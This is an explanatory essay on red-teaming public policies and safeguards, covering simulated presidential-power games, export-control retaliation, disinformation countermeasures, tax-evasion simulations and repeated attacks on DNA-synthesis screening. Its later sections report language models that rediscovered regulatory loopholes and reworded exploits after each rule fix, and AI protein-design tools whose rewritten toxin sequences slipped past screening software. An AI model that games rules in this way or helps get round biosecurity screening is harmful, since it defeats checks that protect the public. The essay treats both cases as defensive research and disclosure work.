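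To tell a failure from a backfire, organisers can ask during a game whether red could have made the same move if blue had done nothing. A landlord who evades a limit by registering flats in relatives' names ends up roughly where he would have been without it, so the limit has failed. The same is true when an opponent stays just under a threshold or finds a lawful way round the rule. But a rival campaign that reports genuine footage in an advertisement as AI-made is using a power that the labelling rule gave it. Without the rule, the advertisement would have stayed on the air, so this move could make the policy backfire.

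This test is rough, because even a policy that people evade uses money and staff that could have gone elsewhere. The control team can check further by playing the scenario without the policy, though a single pair of games won't measure the harm.

### Writing out the harmful path

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has consequences that nobody anticipated, and he gave five reasons. People don't know enough, or they make mistakes, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects, or feel that their values require them to act whatever the consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts, as when drivers hear a warning about petrol shortages and fill their tanks. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen consequences are not always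 undesirable.

A red team should help most with mistakes and with haste driven by wishful thinking, because it has no stake in the result the blue team wants. It helps less when the blue team lacks relevant knowledge, because the red team may lack it too.

Public health researchers usually draw a programme's theory of change as a diagram called a logic model. To look for harm before the programme starts, they can also draw a "dark logic model", which traces the path to a harmful result. England's Young People's Development Programme shows why this might be worth doing. It offered mentoring, education, arts and sport to teenagers at risk of pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. Its evaluators compared 27 sites with 27 similar places without the programme and found nearly four times as many pregnancies among the girls who took part. The evaluators had not assigned teenagers at random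 and lost touch with many of them, but they concluded that the programme was at best ineffective and probably harmful.

They had not expected this, and could only suggest afterwards how it might have happened. Written out as a path, the explanation looks like this:

1. The government gives each site targets for recruiting and keeping teenagers, and pays less attention to whether staff deliver the programme as designed.
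2. Staff who are anxious about the targets look for a captive audience, and schools send pupils to them during lessons.
3. The pupils miss ordinary schooling and feel that adults have labelled them as troublemakers.
4. They spend their time with others chosen for the same reasons, and encourage each other to take risks.
5. Truancy, sexual activity and pregnancies increase.

Interviews and similar research supported the second step. Labelling and mutual encouragement are still hypotheses, partly because nobody planned to measure them. If the evaluators had written down this path at the start, they could have asked pupils how they felt about being sent.

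Researchers in a later project did this work before their trial began. *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, the plan for a trial of local "alcohol health champions", describes how they listed possible harms under five categories, then examined each by considering how people and institutions might interact in unintended ways, comparing similar programmes, or consulting people who knew the area. More recently, *Hospital at home (virtual wards)* used a dark logic model of hospital care in patients' homes to find questions for further research. These models list possible harms and are not evidence that those harms occur.

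Nobody in these public health examples wanted the harm, but a policy game adds a player who does and who will look for a more direct way to cause it than the one the blue team mapped.

### Five games about presidential power

The main evidence on how safeguards fail against such a player comes from the Democracy Futures Project. In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, ran five games in which Donald Trump had won that year's election and was carrying out the authoritarian parts of his plans. The games tested existing checks on a president: lawsuits, Congress's control of spending, state governments, military law and public protest.

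Barton Gellman, a journalist, led the games with Rosa Brooks, a former Defense Department official, and others. There were 175 participants, according to Gellman's account, *How to Harden Our Defenses Against an Authoritarian President* (Brennan Center, 2024). They included former cabinet members, governors, members of Congress, generals and a federal judge, as well as labour leaders, clergy and grassroots organisers. About 35 played in each game, divided into red, blue and "nonaligned" (neutral) teams. Everyone who played the president was a Republican or a former Republican. Two games took place by videoconference and three in a hotel near Washington, where each session lasted six hours.

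Brooks describes the set-ups of the five games in The Bulwark's *Democracy Will Suffer a Relatively Quiet Death. We Simulated It*. The president had a Republican Congress in one game and a closely divided Congress at the start of the other four. Players could act in any area in two games, while the other three focused on immigration, the use of the military at home, and the president's powers to regulate, investigate and prosecute. The organisers told the red team to base its moves on Trump's stated plans.

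One game opened on Inauguration Day, with protesters filling the cities and the president demanding troops. Red invoked the Insurrection Act, which lets a president deploy the military inside the country. Blue challenged this in court, but a neutral judge dismissed the case because courts have read the Act as leaving the decision to the president alone. The House of Representatives, which blue controlled, moved to cut off funding, but the attorney general found the money in the existing budget. A blue governor then called up the state's National Guard before the president could take control of it, and urged its commander to disobey the president. In reality, an officer who did so would face a court-martial.

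Gellman concluded from the five games that a president who controls the executive branch and cares little about legal limits "holds a structural advantage over any lawful effort to restrain him". The Brennan Center's *The Democracy Futures Project* states that the organisers were not predicting who would win the election. Trump won that November, but how closely later events matched the games is a separate question from why blue lost them.

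### How the safeguards failed

Blue's remedies were often slower than red's attacks. In the game about mass deportation, blue put most of its energy into lawsuits, which by Gellman's account could not keep up with events. A family deported in the first week gains little from a court victory two years later. The first version of the labelling rule was also too slow.

This finding depends partly on how quickly courts can act in the game, and whoever runs the game has to set that speed. Real judges can sometimes freeze a policy within days while they consider a case. But faster courts would not have solved all of blue's problems. According to Brooks, the courts mostly let red's actions proceed, and red sometimes ignored the courts when they blocked one. Gellman reports that nobody had a good answer to what should happen if a president defied a court order.

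In two of the five games, red overwhelmed blue by attacking on many fronts at once. One red administration fired inspectors general and generals, opened criminal investigations of political opponents, set up a tax task force to target universities and think tanks, and refused to spend money on programmes it disliked. Blue struggled to respond. It had no leader who could decide which fights mattered most, and its members didn't all work for the same employer, as the six officials facing ten bank rumours did. Brooks writes that grassroots activists distrusted congressional leaders and civil society groups competed for funding.

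The design probably distorted this result in both directions. Reed Galen, a political strategist who played red's media, was given an iPad for posting inflammatory and often untrue messages. He recalls in *America's Dark Future* that the organisers asked for only one post every five minutes, so as not to swamp the other teams. Real propagandists don't limit themselves this way. But a few people around a table also stood in for thousands of lawyers, officials and organisers who could work on many problems at once. "Two out of five" is therefore weak evidence of how often overload would succeed, particularly since the five games had different scenarios.

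Some safeguards were vulnerable because they relied on honest officials whom red could replace. When career prosecutors resisted bringing false criminal charges, they were fired or resigned, and the attorney general found others who were willing. The president also fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for asking too many questions, then a second general who was trying to turn the president's demands into a lawful order.

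This worked for the red team one post at a time, but Gellman doubts that any president could find enough loyal, experienced people to fill thousands of posts. An administration might have plenty of willing prosecutors but too few people who know how to run a payments system.

Blue also counted on neutral players who declined to help. Brooks reports that business leaders and career civil servants "largely kept their heads down", hoping to protect their profits or jobs. Each had a good reason to let someone else object first, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody objects. The judge in the Inauguration Day game, by contrast, did act, by applying the law as courts have interpreted it. Congress would have to change the Act to repair that safeguard, since persuading judges to be braver would not be enough.

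The games also exposed gaps in knowledge. Experienced officials did not know whether city police may stop federal marshals from rounding up people who can't prove their legal status, or what would happen if a governor sent the state's National Guard into a neighbouring state. These findings are among the easiest to act on, because a lawyer could look into the questions before any crisis.

### What held the red team back

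Red rarely got everything it wanted. Its attempt to detain millions of migrants floundered for lack of money and infrastructure. In the Inauguration Day game, a governor on red's side refused to give up the state's National Guard, partly because its members also worked as police officers, firefighters and paramedics.

The military players slowed red by asking questions. Before being fired, the chairman asked the president to define the mission and the rules for using force, and said that military lawyers would have to review those rules. The second general pointed out that calling up every state's Guard would use about half of the forces set aside for emergencies abroad. The president eventually gave up the full call-up, and the defence secretary drafted orders that were not illegal on their face. These officials changed what red did even though red could replace them. Galen, who played on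 the other side, also remembers the military players as a consistent obstacle.

David Rothkopf, who took part throughout the project, adds in The New Republic's *Here’s How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy* that the reactions of markets and foreign governments had some effect on the red team, and that the blue team had isolated successes in the courts, Congress and the states. The red team sometimes had to settle for a smaller version of its plan.

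Luck also helped. When soldiers met protesters, the controller rolled a pair of 20-sided dice, and the result largely averted bloodshed. Gellman calls this "pure good fortune" and notes that another roll could have ended differently, so it should not be counted among the safeguards that worked.

Most of these restraints came from things red needed and could not easily get, such as money, trained people and a governor's cooperation. This suggests that people designing a safeguard should put checks at the steps an opponent can't skip. It also affects how to classify the results, because blue failed to stop red, but red would presumably have gone further without any opposition. Gellman's summary is that the available tools can "deflect, delay and diminish the damage", which describes safeguards that fell short of their aim but still did some good.

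### Objections to the games

Critics have attacked both the premise of the games and the players. InfluenceWatch, a website on advocacy groups run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the project as "left-of-center". The premise gives this charge some support, because the games started from an authoritarian victory and named the candidate. Speaking personally, Rothkopf went on to conclude that everyone should do all they could to get out the vote for Kamala Harris. The Brennan Center took no position on how people should vote. Still, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that some of those involved wanted the games to persuade voters as well as to find weaknesses.

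A hostile premise is legitimate in a test of safeguards, since a game without an attack would not test them. The more serious concern is that red players may have exaggerated their roles. Galen describes the assigned role as "one of the ideological freaks", and people who despise a character may play him as more ruthless or better organised than the real one. Brooks offers some evidence against this, reporting that former Trump officials and other Republicans in the games repeatedly raised the same bleak possibility, that democracy could be lost quietly through audits, investigations and dismissals. But they had all agreed to join a project with this premise, so they were not representative of Republicans.

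Swanson (2024), writing from the left for the anti-war group World BEYOND War, objects that Washington insiders were the wrong people to play the opposition. Swanson argues that insiders turn to lawsuits and hearings and ignore what people abroad have learned about resisting governments without violence. Swanson's examples include the mass protests that forced out Armenia's prime minister in 2018 and Guatemala's president in 2015. But Swanson overlooks the organisers and clergy who took part in the exercise, and a list of successes doesn't show how often such movements fail. Still, Galen, an insider, noticed much the same thing about the blue team, whose first responses were mostly opinion articles, lawsuits and congressional hearings.

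In The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, Brooks partly concedes the point by recommending that Americans learn from movements in other countries and consider work stoppages. So the games are fairly good evidence that experienced insiders' usual methods can fail against a determined president, but weak evidence about methods the blue teams hardly tried.

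### When the opponent copies the tool

A new policy can show an opponent what to do and give it a justification. In *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, David Bray of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes how this happened with technology export controls. The United States strictly limited exports of advanced semiconductors to China. In 2023, China restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make semiconductors, and cited national security, as the United States had. Bray calls these metals rare earths, but they are not. In December 2024, China banned exports of both metals to the United States in principle.

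China has since suspended the ban without abolishing it. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry has extended the suspension, first announced in November 2025, from 27 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. The suspension also covers antimony and superhard materials. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say the new date roughly matches the timing of the current US-China trade truce. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force. China can now use the copied tool to bargain, because it can renew the threat each time the suspension is about to expire.

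China clearly used a similar tool, but it is less clear that the American controls backfired. Showing that they did would require weighing the harm from losing the metals against whatever the controls achieved by slowing China's chip industry, and judging whether China would have restricted the metals anyway in a trade dispute about something else. Bray doesn't make this comparison.

Bray argues that a red team of people and AI systems could have predicted the retaliation and found other suppliers before the controls took effect. Even allowing for hindsight, the prediction did not require much imagination, since a player representing China would only have had to ask which materials American manufacturers bought from China. The US government might have imposed the controls anyway, but it would have known what retaliation to expect.

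Two of Bray's other cases show how a failed intervention can also backfire. Iran evaded American export controls through front companies and intermediaries in other countries, which on its own would be a failure. It then used the same networks to help other countries under similar restrictions, which weakened American controls more widely. Russia used the strictness of the US rules to market its rocket engines, telling foreign buyers that they came with fewer restrictions than American technology.

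Opponents could also copy some of the Brennan Center's suggested repairs. Gellman proposes that states bring criminal prosecutions over unlawful acts committed in the president's name. If the next president came from the other party, hostile states could use the same method against that president's officials. Before blue adopts such a tool, the organisers should give it to red and see what happens.

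### When the defence damages what it protects

In 2019, volunteers at a workshop listed every defence against disinformation they could think of, whether or not anyone had tried it. This "blue" list was meant to match a "red" list they had already made of the techniques that disinformation campaigns use. They wanted the blue list to be complete, so they included censorship, which China was practising. Their only warning to users was to mark a few entries "not recommended".

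The DISARM Foundation, which now maintains both lists, no longer endorses the blue one. In its *Companion Guide to the 2019 ‘Blue’ workshop output* (2024), the foundation's staff and advisers judged 53 of the 140 countermeasures to be largely unproblematic, 58 potentially problematic and 29 highly problematic. They kept the list available because some of its ideas are useful, but advised caution because people were treating it as a checklist.

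Several entries in the worst group would harm what the defenders want to protect. One is to flood disinformation spaces with obviously fake content to dilute the false stories. During an epidemic, this would force people looking for the truth to search through even more rubbish. Another is to set up fake websites that publish the defenders' version of events. If a journalist exposed one, the public would have good reason to distrust the next genuine official site. A third is to file multiple lawsuits against people who spread misinformation, which could also frighten journalists and researchers away from legitimate work.

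The number 29 reflects the foundation's ethical judgments, mainly for groups outside government, and is not a count of policies that backfired. The foundation had no measurements of what happened when people used the countermeasures. Its reviewers disagreed among themselves and chose to err on the side of caution. Some of the entries they objected to, such as hiring away a troll farm's employees, may be improper but would not obviously make public information worse. One entry was so obscure that its meaning is unclear even in the original list.

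Blue teams can easily produce a list like this during a game. Their job is to defeat the red team, and if the control team counts only how many false stories are still spreading, flooding the network will look like a success. The control team should also track whether people can still find reliable information and whether they trust it. It could ask a neutral player to speak for ordinary users, who may object to a countermeasure even when it works.

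### When the answer spreads or confirms the claim

Some responses help the opponent by giving a false claim more attention or by appearing to prove it. The DISARM Foundation warns that censorship typically backfires because it makes the forbidden material more attractive. Some responses that don't suppress anything also backfire.

In the Democracy Futures games, blue organised large protests to show that the public rejected the president's actions. Red presented them as riots. It used deepfakes and agents provocateurs (people who join a protest to start trouble) to produce "evidence" that public safety was out of control, then used this to justify mass arrests and the use of troops. Brooks writes in The New Republic that large protests "consistently backfired". Red had claimed that the country was in disorder, and it could use pictures of the crowds to support that claim. The Treasury's rescue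 in the bank-run scenario has a similar effect.

The organisers differ somewhat on how much the protests hurt blue. In The Bulwark, Brooks says only that they "often" backfired. Gellman describes protest organisers who kept a demonstration peaceful and clergy who stood between the soldiers and the crowd, and he thinks democratic self-defence may ultimately depend on persistent, large-scale protest. The games can't settle this. In the Inauguration Day game, the protests had begun before the first move, so there was no version in which people stayed at home and red needed another excuse. The players and the controller also had to judge how the public would react to the doctored videos. The games do show a plausible way for protests to cause harm, and protest organisers could prepare for it by, for example, recording events themselves.

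The risk of spreading a claim is easier to put into numbers, for example with the Bank of England's notice in the bank-run protocol. Let *h* be the number of people who see the notice and had already heard the rumour, and *n* the number who learn of the rumour from the notice. Suppose the notice reduces the share of the first group who withdraw their money by *a*, and causes a share *b* of the second group to withdraw theirs. The notice increases withdrawals if

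*n* × *b* > *h* × *a*

Suppose, hypothetically, that ten million people see the notice, of whom one million had already heard the rumour. Among that one million, the notice cuts the share who withdraw their money from 10% to 5%, which prevents 50,000 withdrawals. If the notice frightens just 1% of the other nine million into withdrawing, that adds 90,000. The Bank has then made the run worse by 40,000 withdrawals, even though the notice halved withdrawals among the people it was trying to reach.

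With the same percentages, the notice starts to help once more than one in six of the people who see it have already heard the rumour. The percentages are invented, and a real bank would need experiments to estimate them. But the calculation shows why the same notice can backfire on Monday and work on Wednesday, when the rumour has spread. One possible fix is to show the notice only to people who have already heard the rumour.

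The DISARM list includes a related idea, which is to ask journalists not to report false claims that have not yet spread. The foundation notes that this could amount to coercion if a government made the request. For journalists who do report a claim, it suggests a "truth sandwich", which states the truth, then the false claim, then the truth again. Waiting is also risky, as the Southport riots showed, so Blue needs to decide before the crisis how far a rumour must spread to warrant a response.

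### Recognising the mechanisms in play

Observers can look for the signs below during a game. The repairs are suggestions for blue's next version, and red should attack them in turn.

| Mechanism | Sign during play | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Failure:** the remedy is slower than the attack | Blue would probably win its case, but only after the harm is done | Let someone pause the action while the case continues; work back from the date when the harm becomes permanent |
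| **Failure:** red attacks on too many fronts | Blue leaves moves unanswered, or answers whichever is loudest | Agree on priorities beforehand; divide the fronts among groups with one coordinator |
| **Failure:** red replaces the officials who object | Red fires someone and its plan continues unchanged | Require approval from several offices; put the check where red needs scarce skills or money |
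| **Failure:** neutral players decline to act | Blue's plan relies on a court or firm that has promised nothing | Get specific commitments in advance; change the law if the court has no power to help |
| **Backfire:** the opponent copies the tool | Red announces blue's own measure with the names reversed | Find out what blue needs from red, and arrange another source before acting |
| **Backfire:** the defence damages what it protects | False stories decline, but so does trust in true ones | Measure the thing being protected; rule out some countermeasures before play |
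| **Backfire:** the answer spreads or confirms the claim | Red stops making its case and simply quotes or films blue | Answer only people who have heard the claim; admit any part of it that is true |

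## Attack, repair and retest

When blue closes one way round a policy, red looks for another, as it did in the short-term lets example. Blue needs a retest, a new attack on the repaired policy, to find out how much the repair achieved.

### The arithmetic of closing routes

Suppose landlords can get around the city's 90-night limit in three ways. Using relatives' names would allow 10,000 illegal nights a year, taking bookings privately 8,000, and passing guests off as lodgers 3,000. The red team always uses the route still open that allows the most illegal nights.

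| Routes the city has closed | Red's best result (thousands of nights) | Drop since the last repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | |
| Relatives' names | 8 | 2 |
| Relatives' names and private bookings | 3 | 5 |
| All three | 0 | 3 |

Closing the 10-point relatives route reduces harm by only 2 points, because red has another route that is nearly as good. A council that counted illegal nights after this repair might decide that repairs were a waste of money and stop before making the one that would help most. If each repair costs the equivalent of 3 points of harm, closing the relatives route isn't worth it alone, but closing both of the larger routes is, since the two repairs cost 6 points and prevent 7. Closing private bookings first would change nothing, because landlords would carry on using relatives' names.

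The table treats red as one player who uses one route at a time. If thousands of landlords each used their own favourite route, the city might face all 21 points at once, and the first repair would then remove the full 10.

It also assumes that the routes are independent. A record of who sleeps at each address might expose both relatives' names and private bookings, so a single repair would take red from 10 straight to 3. Routes can also support each other. If private bookings are worth 8 only because a landlord can tell an inspector that the guests are lodgers, closing the 3-point route would also weaken the larger one.

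Another assumption is that the red team knows every route. If nobody on it thinks of private bookings, the first retest will give a result of 3, and the city will announce a success that real landlords can undo by taking bookings over the phone.

Finally, a repair may open a new route for red. If the measure against private bookings creates a loophole worth 9, red's best result rises from 8 to 9, and the city has paid for a measure that leaves it worse off. Something similar happened in the labelling game, when red used the commission's new removal power against a genuine advertisement.

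### Tax schemes and auditors that adapt

Tax authorities have been through these rounds with real evaders. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes an American tax shelter called BOSS. The authorities disallowed it and changed their audits to detect it, but the new audits missed a variant later called "Son of BOSS".

Hemberg and colleagues built a simulation in which schemes and audits evolve against each other. One population consists of 100 tax schemes, each a series of transactions between taxpayers and partnerships. The other consists of 100 audit score sheets, which assign points to suspicious kinds of transaction. The points on a sheet must add up to one, because auditors have limited time. In each generation the program keeps the schemes and sheets that do best, varies them and tests them against each other again. A scheme's value to the evader is

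*L* × (1 − *s*)

where *L* is the loss that the scheme lets a taxpayer deduct and *s* is its audit score, which stands for the chance of an audit. A scheme that creates a deduction of $80,000 and has an audit score of 0.25 is worth $60,000. If auditors raise the score to 0.5, the value falls to $40,000, and the evader would do better with a $50,000 scheme that nobody audits. Auditing therefore makes a route less attractive without closing it.

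The researchers ran three versions, each 100 times for 100 generations. When the score sheets could not detect one known scheme, the program discovered that scheme in 34% of runs, and the scheme then took over the population. When the sheets could cover every abusive transaction, no scheme did well. In the remaining version, each sheet had to give zero points to one kind of transaction. Evaders found the gap, auditors moved points to cover it, and another gap opened. This cycle repeated, with new schemes spreading quickly and the audits catching up more slowly.

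The researchers imposed the permanent gap to produce the cycles, so the cycles are not a discovery about real taxpayers. The model also greatly simplifies tax law, and its designers restricted which transactions the program could try. But it shows how a fixed budget can reopen old routes. If the city moves its inspectors from checking the register to looking for private bookings, landlords can go back to using relatives' names. A retest should therefore repeat the old attacks as well as look for new ones.

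A similar problem can arise when the total amount of auditing changes. *Stochastic compliance/evasion dynamics in tax models* (2026) includes a version in which audits become more frequent in proportion to the number of evaders. This directs effort where it is needed, but auditors also ease off as compliance improves.

Liu and colleagues, whose language models rediscovered loopholes that regulators had since closed, also simulated repairs. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it to the model's instructions and continued the simulation. In five of the simulated rule systems, they extended the process from 10 rounds to 100. The highest scores came early in most of these systems, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end.

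Many of the repairs banned the visible form of an exploit but did not address its mechanism. In the simulations of drug patents and credit cards, later plans used the same trick, reworked to fit the wording of the new rules. Liu and colleagues conclude that the cycle of attack and repair does not reach a stable end. However, an AI model wrote the repairs, and an experienced legislative drafter might have written better ones. The researchers treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage.

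The real history of the drug-patent rules shows how long a round can take. In 2003, Congress limited brand-name manufacturers to one 30-month delay per application to sell a generic version. In 2013, the Supreme Court held that manufacturers' payments to settle patent disputes with generic rivals could violate antitrust law. Bills against other delaying tactics, such as moving patients to a slightly changed product, had not passed in 2026. The simulation's repairs came in the same order, although the model may have read about the real ones.

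Lawmakers would prefer to find such routes before anyone uses them. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) reports that only a handful of studies have tried this for tax law. Its method is to translate legal text into a formal language that a planning program can search for loopholes.

### A real safeguard: screening DNA orders

Researchers have also measured attack, repair and retest on safeguard software in daily use. They attacked the software itself instead of role-playing a scenario, and no judge had to estimate whether an attack would work because the software either flagged a sequence or let it through.

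Before filling an order, companies that make DNA use software to check the requested sequence, which often encodes a protein, against known toxins and dangerous pathogens. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They used AI design tools to produce thousands of rewritten versions of ricin, a well-known toxin. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to test them. Their screening missed the rewritten versions because they were no longer similar enough to known sequences.

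On a Microsoft Research podcast in October 2025, Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a repair within a week or two. But the repair had been tested only on ricin, and the team did not want to "overfit to a single example", so it extended the attack to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). Again, the existing software could not reliably detect the rewritten versions. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that further repairs greatly improved detection.

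### What the 97% measures

The best-known result is that the repaired software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, meaning the AI-generated sequences that computer scores rated as more likely to work like the original protein. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint of the *Science* study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports the figure.

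Suppose the tools had produced 1,000 sequences, of which 400 were scored as likely to work. A 97% detection rate would mean that the software caught 388 of those 400. The rate would leave out the other 600, which is sensible because a protein that does nothing is harmless even if the screening misses it. But the figure depends on the scores being accurate. If a working toxin is wrongly scored as unlikely to work, the software can miss it without lowering the detection rate.

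The figure is also an average over several screening tools. Four tools would average 97% whether they caught 100%, 100%, 100% and 88%, or 97% each. Anyone estimating what an attacker could still achieve would want the result for the weakest tool.

The scores came from computer predictions of each protein's shape. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, so a rewritten version with a similar predicted shape has a better chance of working. But the prediction may be wrong, and even a protein with the right overall shape may be inactive. The team made none of the proteins. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University said the risk was serious, but that turning a sequence into enough working toxin was far from simple and required expertise, equipment, time and money.

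The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the predictions in a laboratory, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) found that rewritten proteins could lose their activity even when their predicted shape was right. The design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening.

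So the original vulnerability was probably less dangerous than it appeared from the thousands of missed sequences. For the same reason, nobody knows the detection rate for dangerous proteins that work, which could be higher or lower than 97%. The laboratory study shares three authors with the *Science* paper, so an independent team should repeat it. Its findings are also becoming dated, because a revised abstract limits the conclusion to design tools in common use in early 2024.

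### Testing the repair again

In July 2026, largely the same team published another attack on the repaired software, using a different way of disguising the proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the four tools detected the disguised sequences well without changes. The third missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth raised too many false alarms. Newer versions of both did better, although the developers may have seen the test results before making some of the improvements.

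The researchers discovered the false alarms because they also tested about 1,000 sequences based on harmless proteins. A tool that flagged every order would detect all the dangerous ones, but it would be useless to a company that needs to fill legitimate orders. Similarly, the electoral commission could catch every fake by removing all political advertisements. A retest of the labelling rule should therefore include some honest campaigns, and the blue team should lose points whenever it punishes one.

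The researchers tested dangerous sequences from the earlier study that at least three of the four tools had already caught. That is a good way to find out whether the new disguise defeats the earlier repair, but it doesn't show how well the software would detect sequences from newer design tools.

Wittmann and colleagues also say the repair would stop working if AI tools learned to design working proteins that bear very little resemblance to natural ones, because the software looks for resemblance. Screening would then have to predict what a protein does. Developers have started building systems to do this, but none was ready for use in July 2026. Repairs to the simulated drug-patent rules had a similar problem, because they dealt with how an exploit looked and not with how it worked.

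### Repairing before publishing

Anyone who tests a real safeguard has to decide whom to tell, and when. The screening team adopted the computer security practice of keeping a newly discovered vulnerability secret until a repair is available. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Early on, Jacob Beal, who worked on the repairs at RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom the team could safely tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team decided to include people who could have repeated the experiment themselves within a few hours, because keeping it secret from them would achieve little.

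In about July 2024, the team told the members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, about the vulnerability and the repaired software. The public preprint followed in December and the *Science* paper the next October. Publication took far longer than the first repair. Wittmann says the team spent one and a half to two years working out what to release and how.

Some experts wanted full openness, so that other people could check the work and build better defences, while some wanted to share nothing. The journal's reviewers asked for some of the details the team had withheld. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, said on the podcast that the team reached a compromise by asking, for each item, what someone could do with it and whether publishing it would add to the risk. The team was then able to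 publish more than it had in the preprint.

They divided the withheld material into three tiers: the rewritten sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software flagged, and the computer code. Researchers can apply to IBBIS for access, and a committee checks who they are and why they want it. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can respond. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

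This approach suits software better than law. A company can repair its software without announcing what was wrong, but a legislature usually has to debate an amendment in public, and anyone can see from the text which loophole it closes. Organisers of a policy game could still give the details of an attack to the responsible officials and withhold them from the public. How well that works depends on how quickly those officials can change the rule.

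### Repairs that fit one red team

Using 72 proteins instead of one helped the screening team avoid a repair that worked only for ricin. But the same people produced all the attacks with the same design tools, so the repair could still be too specific to their methods. Someone with different tools might produce sequences that the software is worse at detecting.

The danger is greater in policy games because they have fewer attacks, and those attacks depend more on who is on the red team. If the red team for the lets rule consists of accountants, it will probably attack the register and the ownership papers. After three rounds, the city may have a rule that accountants can't beat but that any landlord can still evade by taking cash at the door.

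Organisers can improve the retest by bringing in new red players and by withholding some attacks from blue. Suppose red has found 12 attacks and the control team shows blue only eight. Blue writes its repairs, and red then tries all 12. If the new rule stops the eight that blue saw but none of the other four, blue has probably written a list of exceptions and left the underlying weakness in place. If it also stops most of the other four, the repair has some general value. Organisers can use each hidden attack this way only once, because blue will have seen it by the next round.

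### When to stop

The obvious time to stop is when red finds nothing new, but this may only mean that red is tired or short of ideas. Blue's supply of ideas can run out too, as it did in the Swedish trials. Suppose a route remains open and each red-team session has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that *n* sessions in a row all miss it is

(1 − 0.2)<sup>*n*</sup>

If the sessions are independent, five would miss it about 33% of the time and ten about 11%. If the same six people come back each week, the tenth session may add almost nothing.

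Two red teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many routes they have both missed. Say team A finds ten routes and team B finds eight, four of which are also on A's list. B has found 40% of A's routes. If it has also found 40% of all the routes, there are 20 in total, because 8 is 40% of 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about six remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. For a policy, the estimate is probably too low, because both teams will notice the obvious routes and both may overlook the obscure ones.

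A count of routes also doesn't show how much harm each one allows. The sponsor could decide beforehand how much harm it can tolerate, and stop when two different red teams in a row fail to exceed that level. In the lets example, a city that could tolerate 3,000 illegal nights would stop after closing the two larger routes. Stopping when the next repair costs more than it gains risks ending the work too early. In the table above, the first repair gained only 2 points, and the city had to look two repairs ahead to see that the work was worthwhile.

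Even a good stopping rule ends only the current set of rounds, because opponents get new tools. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who worked on the screening study, said in October 2025 that its design tools were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. A city could retest its lets rule less often. Once a year might be enough, with an extra test whenever a new booking platform opens and gives landlords a route that no earlier red team could have tried.

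## From a finding to a changed rule

A policy has to be fixed before it can be retested, and the red team usually has no power to fix it. Its findings go to officials who may not have watched the exercise and who have other work to do. Someone who can change the policy has to take charge of each finding, set a deadline, decide whether to fix the weakness or accept it, and then have a red team test the result.

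All of these steps can go wrong. In the short-term lets example, the game showed that the city depends on booking platforms for addresses. If the council hands this finding to its inspectors, they won't be able to fix the problem, because they can't impose a legal duty on a platform. The deadline may also slip for good reason, because a new duty takes months to draft, so the finding's owner also needs to say what will happen in the meantime.

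Leaving a weakness in place can be sensible if closing it would cost more than it saves. But the council should record who decided this, what harm they expected and what new evidence would make them reconsider. Without a record, nobody can tell whether the council accepted the risk or never made a decision. Retests tend to fail unnoticed when an official marks a finding as closed because new guidance exists, and nobody checks whether landlords can still get round the guidance.

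The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, has left an unusually full record of these steps. Four of its reports, from 2006 to 2022, describe undercover tests of the controls on radioactive materials. Like the attacks on DNA-screening software, these were live tests rather than games. Investigators dealt with border inspectors, licensing officials and sellers who did not know about the test.

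### The controls

Hospitals and industry use radioactive materials to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and check welds. Someone could also use them in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers, but has passed much of this work to "agreement states", which run their own compatible programmes. There were 34 agreement states in 2007 and there are now 40.

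An international scale divides quantities into five categories. Category 3 runs from the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury to just under ten times that amount. Category 2 runs from ten times to just under 1,000 times, and category 1 covers 1,000 times or more. The strictest American controls apply to categories 1 and 2.

### 2006: papers at the border

For GAO's *Border Security* (2006), investigators tested whether radiation monitors would detect radioactive material in a car, and watched how inspectors handled the paperwork. Two teams crossed into the United States on the same day in December 2005, one from Canada and one from Mexico. The monitors detected the material both times, and inspectors searched both cars. But the inspectors accepted counterfeit documents, including a fake NRC authorisation, and let both teams in.

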